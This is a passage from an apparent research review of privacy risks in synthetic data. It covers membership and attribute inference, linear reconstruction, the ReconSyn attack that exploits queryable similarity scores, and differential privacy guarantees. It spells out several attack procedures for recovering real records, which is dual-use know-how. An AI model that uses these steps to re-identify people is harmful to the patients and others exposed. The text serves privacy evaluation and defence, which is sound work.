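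The need for a reference sample is a more serious obstacle, though how serious depends on the attacker. An insurer has millions of customer records that may resemble a hospital's, while a curious neighbor has no such records but may not need them to recognize someone as unusual as patient 8. Ward, Wang and Cheng think even an institution would struggle to find a comparable set of linked tables, since such data are scarce, which is why organizations release synthetic versions. Their attack used no reference sample and still found 15% of members in its best case.

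## Whether an attacker can learn a person's undisclosed attributes

An attacker who uses synthetic data to guess people's attributes may be right most of the time without learning anything private. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attacker who uses a synthetic file about people's jobs to guess the sex of construction workers. The attacker guesses "male" every time and is right 98% of the time, because 98% of construction workers are men. The guess would work just as well on a worker whose record was never in the source data.

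A leak is only the extra accuracy that a person's record gives an attacker, as in the EDPB's comparison with and without that record. In a hypothetical case, a large hospital publishes a synthetic file, and an insurer that knows two patients' ages, towns and former jobs tries to guess their diagnoses.

| Patient | Insurer's confidence without the patient's record | Confidence with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
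| Rosa, kidney disease | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Victor, lung disease | 95% | 95% | None |

The generator has reproduced much of Rosa's record in its output. Victor is a retired miner, and nearly all the retired miners in the file have lung disease, whether or not the hospital includes his record. The insurer becomes equally sure of both diagnoses, but only Rosa's has leaked from her own record.

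Researchers disagree about how to express the gain. Rosa's gain is 35 points, but so is a rise from 10% to 45%, which leaves the insurer much less certain. Francis and Wagner prefer to divide the gain by the initial doubt, which gives 88% for Rosa (35/40) and 39% for the other case (35/90). Their measure is less reliable when the first figure is very high. A rise from 99% to 99.9% scores 90%, although it could easily be measurement error.

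### What other people's records reveal

Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography defend this distinction in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). Once studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. Bun and colleagues argue that calling this a violation of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack". They were responding to researchers who had predicted voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the US Census Bureau's new privacy protection as without it. The researchers took this as a sign that the protection was weak, but Bun and colleagues thought it suggested that the protected data were still useful.

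Han and Wang object in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that an accurate inference from other people's records can itself disclose private information. Victor might agree, since the insurer will treat him as if it had read his file. But the hospital could protect him only by hiding the link between mining and lung disease, which doctors need to know. Rules on how insurers use data would therefore help him more.

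The distinction is less clear when people's records depend on each other. If Patient 8's sister also attended the clinic and also had hereditary porphyria, the disease would stay in the output after the clinic removed Patient 8's record. The comparison would then wrongly treat Patient 8's diagnosis as a general pattern. Francis and Wagner give joint bank accounts as another example. They recommend either removing dependent records first or using a prediction method that is less sensitive to them.

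### Turning statistics into equations

An attacker can also exploit a file that contains no copied records. In *Research highlights*, Desfontaines describes a theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who proved that anyone with enough reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset can reconstruct part of it. Suppose an attacker knows the age band and sex of all eight patients at the clinic, and the clinic publishes three counts:

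- None of the three patients in their thirties has diabetes.
- Two of the four men have diabetes.
- Three of the four patients in their sixties have diabetes.

The only man outside his sixties is Patient 3, who is in his thirties and so doesn't have diabetes. Both diabetic men must therefore be in their sixties. Three patients in that age band have diabetes, so the third must be Patient 4, the only woman in it. Each count covers at least three people, but together the counts reveal her diagnosis with certainty.

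The clinic could reveal the same counts through synthetic data without publishing them, because its naive Bayes generator preserves them. In a large synthetic file, about two records in eight will describe diabetic men and three in eight will describe diabetic people in their sixties. The attacker multiplies these fractions by the number of patients to recover the counts, then solves the puzzle as before.

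Patient 4 is therefore more exposed than the neighbor's two-in-three guess suggested. An attacker who knows everyone's age and sex can be certain of the patient's undisclosed attribute if the file is large enough for chance variation to average out.

### The linear reconstruction attack

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, turned this idea into a practical attack. Statistics from synthetic data are only approximately right, so the equations usually contradict one another. The attacker therefore looks for the answer that fits them best:

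1. The attacker lists thousands of statistics that combine the secret attribute with two known ones. If sex is the secret, one might be the share of people who are married, employed and female.
2. For each statistic, the attacker finds the proportion of women among married, employed people in the synthetic file. Multiplying this by the real share of married, employed people, which the attacker knows, gives an estimate, rⱼ.
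3. The attacker assigns every real person an unknown, tᵢ, which would be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The real value of each statistic is the sum of the unknowns for the people in that group, Gⱼ, divided by the total number of people, n.
4. A standard optimization method, linear programming, finds values of tᵢ between 0 and 1 that minimize the total error, Σⱼ |rⱼ − (1/n) Σ tᵢ|, where the inner sum covers the people in Gⱼ.
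5. The attacker rounds the target's value to 0 or 1.

The researchers set each target's secret attribute by a coin flip before fitting the generator, so that it couldn't be guessed from general patterns. Knowing how sex usually relates to work or marriage didn't help, and anyone guessing without the synthetic data would be right half the time.

The tests of the attack used samples of 1,000 records from two sources, with 500 trials in each setting. The secret attribute was sex in a US Census Bureau survey of Californians, and whether an advanced life support unit was involved in San Francisco fire department calls. The attack did best against RAP, a generator that fits its output to selected marginals.

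| Synthetic records released | Correct guesses, census survey | Correct guesses, fire calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

These are leaks under the with-and-without comparison, because the coin flip made the target's record the only source of the answer. The researchers also chose targets at random from everyone with a unique combination of known attributes. In the earlier membership tests by Stadler and colleagues, random targets were almost fully protected, and only outliers were exposed.

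The attack failed against CTGAN, a generative adversarial network, with a success rate close to 50% at every size. But CTGAN also reproduced the data poorly. Its average error on the statistics the researchers checked never fell below their limit of 0.20. None of the three main generators they tested without differential privacy met that limit while keeping the attack success rate below 60%. The researchers chose both cutoffs, and an analyst with a simple question might accept larger errors.

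A customer who can draw from a generator at will can easily obtain a million synthetic records based on a thousand real ones, although datasets are rarely released in that proportion. A safety test on a small file would therefore be little help in judging the risk of selling such access.

A harder assumption to accept is that the attacker knows every attribute except the secret one for everyone in the source data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that agencies sometimes release the same data in several forms. The US Survey of Income and Program Participation, for example, is available both as real respondents' records and as synthetic data combined with tax information. A company that handles a hospital's billing might have comparable data on patients, but a patient's neighbor would not. Computing power is not an obstacle, since one attack took less than half an hour even in the slowest test.

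### Comparing people inside and outside the source data

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, ran 14 attacks on 13 ways of protecting data, including two older methods that publish altered real records. They retested the linear reconstruction attack on eight combinations of dataset and secret attribute. On six of them, a random forest, an ordinary prediction model trained on the released file, predicted the attribute more accurately, so an attacker can evidently do well with standard software. Golob et al. did not test RAP or releases of a million records, so the earlier results stand.

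The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of generator. On any one release, the three best attacks scored within about three points of one another, while the random forest's score ranged from 16 to 52 depending on how the holder protected the data.

Golob and colleagues tested their attack on two groups from the same population, one in the source data and one outside it, to separate leaks from general patterns. The table gives their results for guessing whether a person's income was high or low, using 1,000 records from a US census dataset. They gave more weight to correct guesses of the rarer answer, so always giving the same answer would score 50.

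| Method | Score, people in the source data | Score, people outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (removes rare records and publishes the rest) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping (exchanges values between real records) | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop (models one column after another) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

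The first three gaps reflect leaks, and the last two are small enough to be chance. The attack inferred incomes almost as well for people whose records Synthpop had never used, so someone who saw only the first column might wrongly think that Synthpop had exposed many people's incomes.

These results are some of the best evidence for an exemption. Most of the synthetic generators showed no measurable average leak, and cell suppression, which publishes real records, leaked the most. But TabDDPM leaked about as much as rank swapping, and a law that exempts all synthetic data would treat it the same as Synthpop. TabDDPM seemed to leak less with more source data. On a diabetes survey, the random forest's score fell from 75.1 to 47.7 as the sample grew from 1,000 people to 100,000, although those scores include general patterns as well as leaks.

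The comparison also needs people outside the source data, but a census is meant to include everyone. Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, argues that statisticians need a different way to decide which inferences are acceptable when they synthesize an entire population. Luxembourg's synthetic census is an example. Refitting its generator once for each resident, with that resident left out, would be impractical.

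### Published figures that do not show a leak

Several well-known results shrank or disappeared when researchers used a better baseline. In a 2014 study that Francis and Wagner describe, researchers attacked a model for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack did 22 points better than guessing from the overall distribution of the unknown attribute, and the researchers concluded that the model endangered patients' privacy. But the attack did only 3 points better on patients in the training data than on patients outside it.

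In 2019 the Census Bureau's John Abowd said that an attack on the published tables of the 2010 US census could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population and re-identify 17%. Two outside researchers then got similar reconstruction results by assigning attributes at random from national statistics. Francis later showed that guessing the majority race or ethnicity in each census block worked better than the attack's guesses.

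A revised analysis in 2023 excluded everyone who belonged to their block's majority. Among the rest, the attack could predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the country's population, or more than 900,000 people. That is better evidence of a leak, but the Bureau compared the attack with random guessing among those remaining because it considered a full with-and-without test too expensive. Francis is a party to this dispute, and Bun and colleagues judged the 2010 protections far more harshly, calling them "roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses".

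An attacker's accuracy alone doesn't show whether synthetic data leaks personal attributes. In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), attackers who trained a model on synthetic records guessed income with about 73% to 75% balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on each income group. Training on the real records gave the same result. This comparison doesn't demonstrate a leak or rule one out, since the real records could leak too. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) describes a better control, a separate sample from the same population that the attacker never sees. The researchers use it to check whether synthetic values lie closer to the real ones than ordinary prediction would explain.

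In one of Golob and colleagues' tests, an attack on TabDDPM scored 90 at inferring the numeric code for a person's level of education. The attacker already knew that level in words, so the score is less alarming than it sounds.

Claims to have recovered whole records need a similar check. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, imagine that every large collection of images includes the Mona Lisa. An attacker who "recovers" it has learned nothing about any particular collection, whereas recovering a private citizen's photo would be a real breach. They propose judging an attacker's output z against both the actual dataset S and a fresh dataset T from the same population. A release is safe if, for every attacker,

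Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[z matches T] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that set how much extra success is tolerable. At the clinic, an attacker who outputs "woman in her thirties with asthma" would probably be right about many other clinics too. "Woman in her eighties with porphyria" would match very few of them.

### When only a few people are exposed

The memorization gaps in Golob and colleagues' table are averages, so a generator could expose a few people without a visible gap. In a separate test on 10,000 records, they measured attacks on the 10% of people with the most unusual known attributes. With TabDDPM, attacks scored 3.4 times as high on these people as on everyone else. Attack scores for American Indian and Alaska Native people, about 1% of the sample, were seven times those for white people. With Synthpop, unusual people were at no greater risk than others. These scores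 include what an attacker could infer even about people outside the source data, but the contrast between the two generators suggests that TabDDPM caused the higher risk to unusual people.

Francis and Wagner therefore let an attacker decline to guess when unsure. They measure precision, the share of guesses that are correct, and recall, which they define as the share of targets the attacker makes a guess about. They also compute the baseline from the real data, excluding the target, so that a poor synthetic file can't make the baseline artificially weak. In their experiments on moderately anonymized data, more than a quarter of the attacks counted as a risk under this method but as safe under the earlier one.

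Francis and Wagner would still call data strongly anonymous if an attack raised precision from 10% to 92% but worked on only one person in a thousand, because few attackers would bother with such poor odds. In the European Commission's trial on half a million cancer records, one in a thousand would be 500 patients. A release that passes their test could still fail under the EDPB's draft, which covers every individual.

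### Matching attacks to legal risks

Ganev and De Cristofaro match each of the three risks in European regulators' older guidance to a type of attack that a data holder can use to test for that risk.

| Legal risk | Attack | What the attack leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing: compare the generator's behavior with and without a person's record | A synthetic row whose unusual combination of values points to someone |
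| Linkability | Membership inference | Direct matches between synthetic records and an outside database |
| Inference | Attribute inference, counting only the gain from the person's own record | Conclusions that hold equally for people outside the source data |

They treat reconstruction as a test of all three, since an attacker who recovers a whole record has singled someone out and learned everything in it. Reconstruction includes attacks that exploit a vendor's own privacy scores.

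The pairings are more useful for showing that data are unsafe than that they are safe. Ganev and De Cristofaro say that a successful attack is evidence of the matching risk. But they concede that their list is not exhaustive, and they set no success rate at which data stop being anonymous. Their summary lists published attacks for linkability and inference, but none for differencing.

The legal categories are also hard to separate. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, point out that the older guidance defines linkability as connecting two records about the same person or group. Whatever an attacker already knows about a target could count as a linked record, so almost any attack could fall under linkability. Other researchers recognize only two risks: identifying someone and learning something new about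 them.

A holder can't rely on one attack to represent the rest. Golob and colleagues ranked 10,000 people in TabDDPM's source data by their exposure to a simple membership attack and, separately, to an attribute attack. Of these people, 3,269 were in the more exposed half of one ranking and the less exposed half of the other. Those flagged only by the membership attack were mostly typical people with a near-copy of their record in the release, while those flagged only by the attribute attack had more unusual backgrounds and were more often women and members of racial minorities.

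## Whether similarity tests can show that a release is safe

Attacking every release before publishing it takes time and skill, so many companies run a simpler check of how closely the synthetic rows resemble the real ones. If that check could show that a release is safe, a law could exempt any file that passed.

The usual scores compare three tables: the source data D, the synthetic data S, and a set of held-out records H. H describes real people from the same population, but the generator was not trained on their records. Unrelated people often have similar records, and H shows how much resemblance to expect by chance.

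For any row s, let d₁(s) be the distance to the nearest record in D and d₂(s) the distance to the second nearest. Distance can be the number of columns that differ or, for numerical data, straight-line distance.

| Score | Formula | The file passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Identical match share (IMS) | Share of rows that have an exact copy in D | The share for S is no higher than for H |
| Distance to closest record (DCR) | d₁(s) | The 5th percentile over S is at least as high as over H |
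| Nearest-neighbor distance ratio (NNDR) | d₁(s) / d₂(s) | The 5th percentile over S is at least as high as over H |

The ratio is meant to protect outliers. If a synthetic row is 0.01 from the nearest patient and 0.80 from the second nearest, its ratio is close to zero, which suggests the row is a copy. A row in a crowded part of the data might be 0.20 from the nearest patient and 0.22 from the second nearest, a ratio of 0.91.

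*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) takes these pass rules from a 2020 article by MOSTLY AI, which called data that passed all three tests "truly anonymous".

### One near-copy in a thousand rows

Suppose a hospital fits a generator to 1,000 patient records, holds back another 1,000, and produces 1,000 synthetic rows. One row describes an 86-year-old woman with porphyria. The hospital's only porphyria patient is 87, and the row matches her in every column except age.

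| Score | The near-copy | All synthetic rows | Held-out records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | Not identical | 0% | 0% | Pass |
| DCR | 0.01 | 0.22 (5th percentile) | 0.20 (5th percentile) | Pass |
| NNDR | 0.01 | 0.61 (5th percentile) | 0.60 (5th percentile) | Pass |

The 5th percentile of 1,000 distances is roughly the 50th smallest. The near-copy has the smallest distance, so moving it closer to the real patient would not change the 50th smallest. The hospital could release near-copies of 49 patients and still pass, provided the other 951 rows were far enough from any real patient.

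Ganev and De Cristofaro built a more extreme case by hand. Their file contained every outlier in the source data, each moved very slightly, plus a huge number of copies of one ordinary point. It passed all three tests. No sensible generator would produce such a file, but the example shows that the pass rules exclude very little.

The hospital could try deleting any synthetic row that is too close to a real one, and some vendors sell filters that do this. At the small clinic, a filter that removed exact matches would leave only women in their sixties with asthma, the one combination that the naive Bayes generator invents. A filter can also expose the people it is supposed to hide. An attacker who draws enough filtered data can find a real outlier by noticing which synthetic rows are missing. Ganev and De Cristofaro located every outlier this way in data with two columns, but only about 1%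 in twelve hours with four, so the method works poorly for searching a wide table. It works much better for checking one suspected record, if the attacker can request rows of a chosen kind from the generator.

The tests also fail harmless files. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that a synthetic row can lie close to a real one because many patients are alike. Comparing against held-out records is meant to correct for this, but the pass rule leaves no margin for chance. A fresh sample from the same population should fail a distance test about half the time, because it will happen to lie slightly closer to the source data than the held-out records do.

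Ganev (2024), in *Synthetic Data, Similarity-based Privacy Metrics, and Regulatory (Non-)Compliance*, drew 1,000 such samples from a known distribution without fitting a generator, so none could leak anything. Only 48% passed the DCR test, 38% passed the NNDR test, and 27.4% passed all three tests. At that rate, a company that kept drawing new files would need fewer than four attempts on average to get one that passed, and redrawing would not protect its patients any better.

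### When users can query the scores

Some vendors show customers the similarity scores for each generated file as evidence that the file is private. The scores are calculated from the source data, so each one reveals a little about that data.

Suppose a customer wants to know whether patient 8 was in the source data. The customer runs a similarity test on a synthetic file, adds patient 8's row, and runs the test again. If the number of identical matches rises, the source data included patient 8 or someone with exactly the same record. Ganev and De Cristofaro tried this attack on an outlier, using five generators. It was always right and took less than a second. Three conventional membership attacks on the same target had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95, and some took more than 100 hours.

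Their main attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records without starting from a known person:

1. The attacker draws a large synthetic sample, sorts it into clusters, and looks for outliers in the smallest ones.
2. The attacker finds how far each candidate row is from the nearest real record by submitting it with many copies of a common row whose distance is already known. Suppose 100 copies each differ from their nearest real record in two columns. If the average for all 101 rows is 203/101, the candidate must differ in three. The copies also help the file pass the tests.
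3. A candidate at distance zero is a real record. The attacker keeps drawing synthetic data and collecting these.
4. The attacker then repairs the near misses, changing one column at a time and watching whether the distance falls.

At the clinic, an attacker who submitted "man in his eighties with porphyria" would learn that the nearest real record differs in one column. Changing the sex would bring the distance to zero and confirm patient 8's record.

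The table shows the share of outliers that ReconSyn recovered from two US census datasets, before and after the repair step.

| Generator | Adult, before | Adult, after | Census, before | Census, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 44% | 95% | 54% | 98% |
| MST | 5% | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| DPGAN | 2% | 78% | 15% | 82% |
| PATE-GAN | 2% | 81% | 37% | 83% |
| CTGAN | 0% | 80% | 74% | 90% |

Across all the datasets, the attack recovered between 78% and 100% of outliers, and every record it reported was real. The attacker had to draw from the generator up to 5,000 times, edit the files before scoring them, and see the scores whenever a file passed, but didn't need similar data or knowledge of the generator's type.

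Most of this leakage came from the scores. CTGAN never reproduced an outlier from the Adult data, yet the attacker recovered 80% of them. On a smaller version with six columns, the attack still recovered more than 95% of outliers when the researchers fitted the generators with differential privacy. It recovered about 79% of all records even when the "generator" picked values at random. Six columns allow only about 100,000 combinations, so an attacker who can check guesses against the source data will eventually find most of the real records.

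ReconSyn is therefore a good reason not to let outsiders query the scores, but weak evidence that an ordinary synthetic file exposes anyone. When Ganev and De Cristofaro limited the attack to one synthetic file and one set of scores, it recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the six-column data, where at most 32% of its guesses were right, and none in the other datasets.

Ganev and De Cristofaro doubt that vendors can easily cut off access to the similarity tests, because customers want proof of compliance and often run the software on their own premises, where the vendor can't count queries. But a hospital's own staff may already be allowed to see its patient records, so the danger comes mainly from outside users. Ganev worked for Hazy, a synthetic data vendor, at the time. After he and De Cristofaro shared their results with two other companies, one stopped offering similarity filters alongside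 differential privacy, and the other began supporting differential privacy.

### Files that pass and still leak

A hospital that doesn't publish its similarity scores still needs to know whether a passing score shows that a release is safe. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The DCR Delusion* by running membership attacks on files that had passed. Ganev also co-authored this study.

The researchers tested three older generators on three datasets and attacked 100 outliers in each of the nine combinations. In seven combinations, every synthetic file passed all three tests. In most combinations, the attacks reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant share of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. With a generator called Baynet and UK census data, 12% of files failed, but the attack worked as well on the files that passed as on the full set.

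People who were not outliers were also at risk. When Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 people in one source dataset, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. Yet every file passed the similarity tests at every cutoff they tried, from the smallest distance up to the 10th percentile.

The person whose membership was easiest to detect was the only one in the Adult data born in the Netherlands. CTGAN produced "Holland-Netherlands" as a country of birth in 92% of its synthetic files when the source data included this person's record, and in none when it didn't. The synthetic rows with that value were not especially close to the real person in other respects, so a distance score could not detect the leak. A rule that merged rare categories, like MOSTLY AI's, would probably have prevented it, but a similarity test would not have shown the holder that the rule was needed.

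Ten files from each of two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, also passed the DCR test. An attacker with only the synthetic data could identify more than 5% of members in most of these files without wrongly flagging any of the 200 non-members. Scoring records at random would identify about 0.5%. An attacker with full access to the model identified more than 20% of members in all ten TabDDPM files and in more than half of the ClavaDDPM files.

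These attackers knew the type of generator and had similar real records, and against the older generators they built 1,000 shadow models for each target. A curious neighbor could not do this, but the results still show that similarity tests can't distinguish files that resist such an attacker from files that don't.

Some methods can expose real records without producing close copies of them. SMOTE places each synthetic row on a straight line between two real records, and the row may be far from both. If an attacker finds three synthetic rows on one line, that line probably runs through two real records, and two such lines meet at a real record. According to *Neighborhood Watch*, an attack based on this idea recovered an average of 85% of the targeted records across eight datasets, with no false recoveries.

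### What the scores are good for

Defenders of similarity tests can point out that few organizations could practically run Yao and colleagues' attacks. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes a company with billions of records that it refreshes every week. Building shadow models before each release would delay the data long enough to make them less valuable. Similarity scores take minutes to compute, require no assumptions about the attacker, and don't make the data less accurate. Ganev and De Cristofaro conceded most of these advantages in 2026, though they still think the scores fall short of what the law requires.

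The best evidence for the scores comes from Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, several of whom work for the vendor Aindo. They created leaks of known size by taking real records that no generator had used and mixing in between 20% and 100% of the source data. DCR rose in step with the leak, from about 0 to 1. They also overfitted generators to make them memorize more. On Texas hospital data, an overfitted language-model generator scored 0.48 on DCR and 0.67 on an attack that looks for unique people. The identical match share was only 0.02, so a holder who checked only for exact copies would have missed the problem.

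Plasencia Palacios and colleagues found that the similarity scores correlated strongly with the results of the attacks and usually took less time to compute. DCR took between 7 and 135 seconds, while one attribute attack took more than an hour on census data. But another attribute attack was the fastest test, taking less than a second, so speed is not always a reason to prefer similarity scores.

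Plasencia Palacios and colleagues' results are compatible with Yao and colleagues' because the two studies looked for different things. The smallest leak that Plasencia Palacios and colleagues planted was a fifth of the source data. Their version of DCR counts the synthetic rows that lie closer to a real record than 98% of the comparison records do. In a file of 1,000 rows, about 20 would be that close by chance. One near-copy would raise the count to 21 and change the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.001. They also tested only attacks that use the published file. Many of these attacks also look for close or unusual rows, so some agreement with a distance score was likely.

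Similarity tests that start from the real records can also miss a leak that affects one person. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a test that measures the share of source records that are closer to their nearest synthetic row than to their nearest held-out record. A share well above 50% indicates a leak. In a dataset of 1,000 people, one badly exposed person raises the share by at most 0.1 percentage points.

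A hospital that publishes one file and keeps the scores private can therefore use them to detect a generator that has copied much of its source data. A very bad score is a good reason to stop a release. But the EDPB's test covers every patient, and a passing score gives little information about any particular one.

Researchers often conclude more from a passed similarity test than it shows. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reported that none of its synthetic rows were unusually close to the real ones, and concluded that its generator did not leak individual records, even with only 30 examples. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) is more careful, noting that a lack of exact matches doesn't prove privacy, just as finding them doesn't prove memorization.

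### What a failed attack proves

If similarity scores can't show that a synthetic file is safe, its holder might instead attack the file and report that the attack failed. That failure is stronger evidence of safety when the attack would usually succeed against a file that leaks.

Suppose half of all releases of a certain kind leak, and an attack never raises a false alarm. If the attack detects 80% of leaky releases and finds no leak in a given release, the chance that the release leaks falls from 50% to about 17%. If the attack detects only 10% of them, the chance falls only to 47%, so the holder has learned almost nothing.

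Measured privacy risk can vary widely with the choice of attack. When Ganev and De Cristofaro ran the three conventional membership attacks on an outlier in CTGAN's source data, the AUCs were 0.56, 0.65 and 0.80. A hospital that had run only the weakest attack would have been reassured. It also can't just pick the best attack in advance, because no single attack came close to performing best on every dataset in Ward and colleagues' benchmark.

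A holder can make a failed attack more informative by first checking that the attack works on a file known to leak. *CoRTeC* (2026) does this by presenting 900 real training rows, plus 200 of the attack's targets, as synthetic data. If an attack misses these, its failure on the actual release isn't evidence that the release is safe. But an attack that catches hundreds of exact copies might still miss one patient with a rare disease. A better check would also plant one unusual person's record and test whether the attack finds it. *CoRTeC* also counts attacks that do worse than chance, since an attacker could reverse their answers.

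The number of people tested matters too. If an attack fails on all 300 randomly chosen patients, it could still succeed on up to 1% of the rest, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a dataset of half a million cancer patients, that would be up to 5,000 people. Testing only those who look most exposed is more efficient, but Yao and colleagues found that their method of choosing outliers missed many of the vulnerable records.

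Attacks also improve after a file is public. Avatar, a commercial method that hospitals use, creates each synthetic patient by blending a few similar real ones. Its developers promised "no risk of reidentification" and supported the claim with DCR, NNDR and two scores of their own. Two multiple sclerosis studies then released synthetic patients made with Avatar, using a setting that blends only two real people at a time. In August 2026, *Neighborhood Watch* adapted the attack that exploits SMOTE's straight lines and found that it worked on Avatar at that setting.

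## What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Differential privacy limits what any attack on synthetic data can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The limit comes from how the data is generated, so a hospital has to build it into that process and can't establish it by testing a finished file.

### The definition

The limit applies to the same comparison as the EDPB's, with and without one person's data. A process A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

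Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every choice of D, D′ and O.

- D and D′ are datasets that are identical except that one of them includes one more person's data. The condition must hold whichever of the two comes first.
- A(D) is what the process releases after running on D. The process must involve chance, so that each release has a probability.
- O is any set of possible releases, such as all the synthetic files that contain a patient with porphyria.
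- ε (epsilon), the privacy budget, sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0.1 one can be about 11% larger than the other. At ε = 1 it can be 2.7 times as large, and at ε = 8 almost 3,000 times.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break that ratio.

Patient 8 gets the same limit as patient 2, because the condition covers every possible person. The clinic's naive Bayes generator fails the condition because its output can contain porphyria if patient 8 is in the source data but never if she isn't. When δ is zero, no value of ε allows this, because the limit is a multiple of the probability of porphyria appearing without her, which is zero.

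The allowance δ has to be tiny. A program that published each patient's full record with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε at zero. Researchers often set δ to 1 in 100,000. With that setting, the program would expose an average of five people in a dataset of half a million cancer patients. The definition alone doesn't rule out such a program, although standard methods of adding noise don't fail in this way.

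### Adding noise to the clinic's counts

The clinic can make its naive Bayes generator differentially private by adding noise to the two tables of counts behind it:

1. Before looking at its files, the clinic lists all the diagnoses and age bands that could occur. If it took the list from its own files, the word "porphyria" would give patient 8 away.
2. The clinic works out how much one person can matter. Adding or removing a patient changes one cell in each table, by one.
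3. To every cell, including the empty ones, the clinic adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, so shifting a count by one changes the probability of any noisy result by a factor of at most e^(ε/2).
4. The factors for the two tables multiply to e^ε, which is the limit in the definition, with δ at zero.
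5. The clinic sets negative counts to zero, turns the counts into proportions and draws records as before.

At ε = 1, the noisy count for porphyria patients in their eighties is above zero 70% of the time if patient 8 is in the source data, and 50% of the time if she isn't. A patient like this in the output is therefore weak evidence that patient 8 exists.

But the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, and no cell in the clinic's age table has more than three patients, so the output is nearly worthless. In a hospital table with 3,000 patients in a cell, the same noise would change the count by about 0.1%.

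When a dataset has dozens of columns, a generator can't measure every combination of them, so two widely used generators, MST and AIM, choose which tables of counts to measure. Both start with single columns, as Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) explain in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*. MST then adds pairs that link all the columns in a tree, while AIM keeps adding the tables it estimates to be most important. Because the choice depends on the source data, it must be partly random and uses some of the privacy budget. Both generators then add noise to the counts and fit a model that matches the noisy counts as closely as possible.

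For neural networks, developers usually add the noise during training. At each step, the software works out how each record would change the network, caps the size of that change, sums the changes and adds noise to the total. Sidorenko and Tiwald list this method as an option in MOSTLY AI's generator.

### Why drawing more records costs nothing

Once the clinic has its noisy tables, it can draw synthetic records without using the patient files again. A calculation that never uses those files can't reveal more about them than the tables already do. A customer who draws a million records can average out the randomness of the sampling, as the linear reconstruction attack did, but will get the noisy counts instead of the real ones.

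Going back to the source data does weaken privacy, and the budgets add up. If a hospital refits its generator every month at ε = 1, a patient who stays in the data all year has a total ε of 12. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out the same problem with similarity scores. A vendor adding noise to protect the scores would have to use more of the privacy budget for each new file, and would lose the advantage of unlimited sampling.

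### What epsilon allows an attacker to do

A membership attack flags a person when the release falls in some set O. With δ at zero, the definition therefore limits the attack's true positive rate (TPR) to a multiple of its false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.

Applying the definition to the releases that don't trigger a flag gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR), and both limits apply to any attack. The attacker's odds that someone is a member can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. The last two columns of the table apply this last rule to an attacker who sets the flag threshold as strictly as is useful.

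| ε | Most members an attack can flag at a 1% FPR | Highest chance of membership after a flag, from 1% | Highest chance of membership after a flag, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, an insurer that checks ordinary applicants against a cancer registry learns almost nothing, even if it knows every other record in the registry. At ε = 8, the guarantee would not rule out an attack that identifies nearly everyone. At any ε above about 2.9, it would not rule out the 18% detection rate that the best attacks achieved on LLaMA's synthetic rows.

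Ganev and De Cristofaro report that around half of the leading vendors offer differentially private generators. The label alone gives little information about how strong a generator's privacy guarantee is, because a vendor can use it truthfully at both ε = 1 and ε = 8.

### One limit for several kinds of attack

An attacker may want to learn more than whether a person's record is in the data. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that one formula covers singling a person out, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. The proof assumes an attacker who knows how the process works and has every record except the target's. In the formula, the attacker's chance of success without the release replaces the false positive rate, and the chance with the release replaces the true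 positive rate.

Without Rosa's record, the insurer had a 60% chance of guessing her kidney disease. At ε = 1, a release that includes her record can raise that chance to at most 85%, so the guarantee would have ruled out the 95% in the earlier example. At ε = 4, the limit is over 99%. Differential privacy doesn't make Victor's lung disease any harder to guess.

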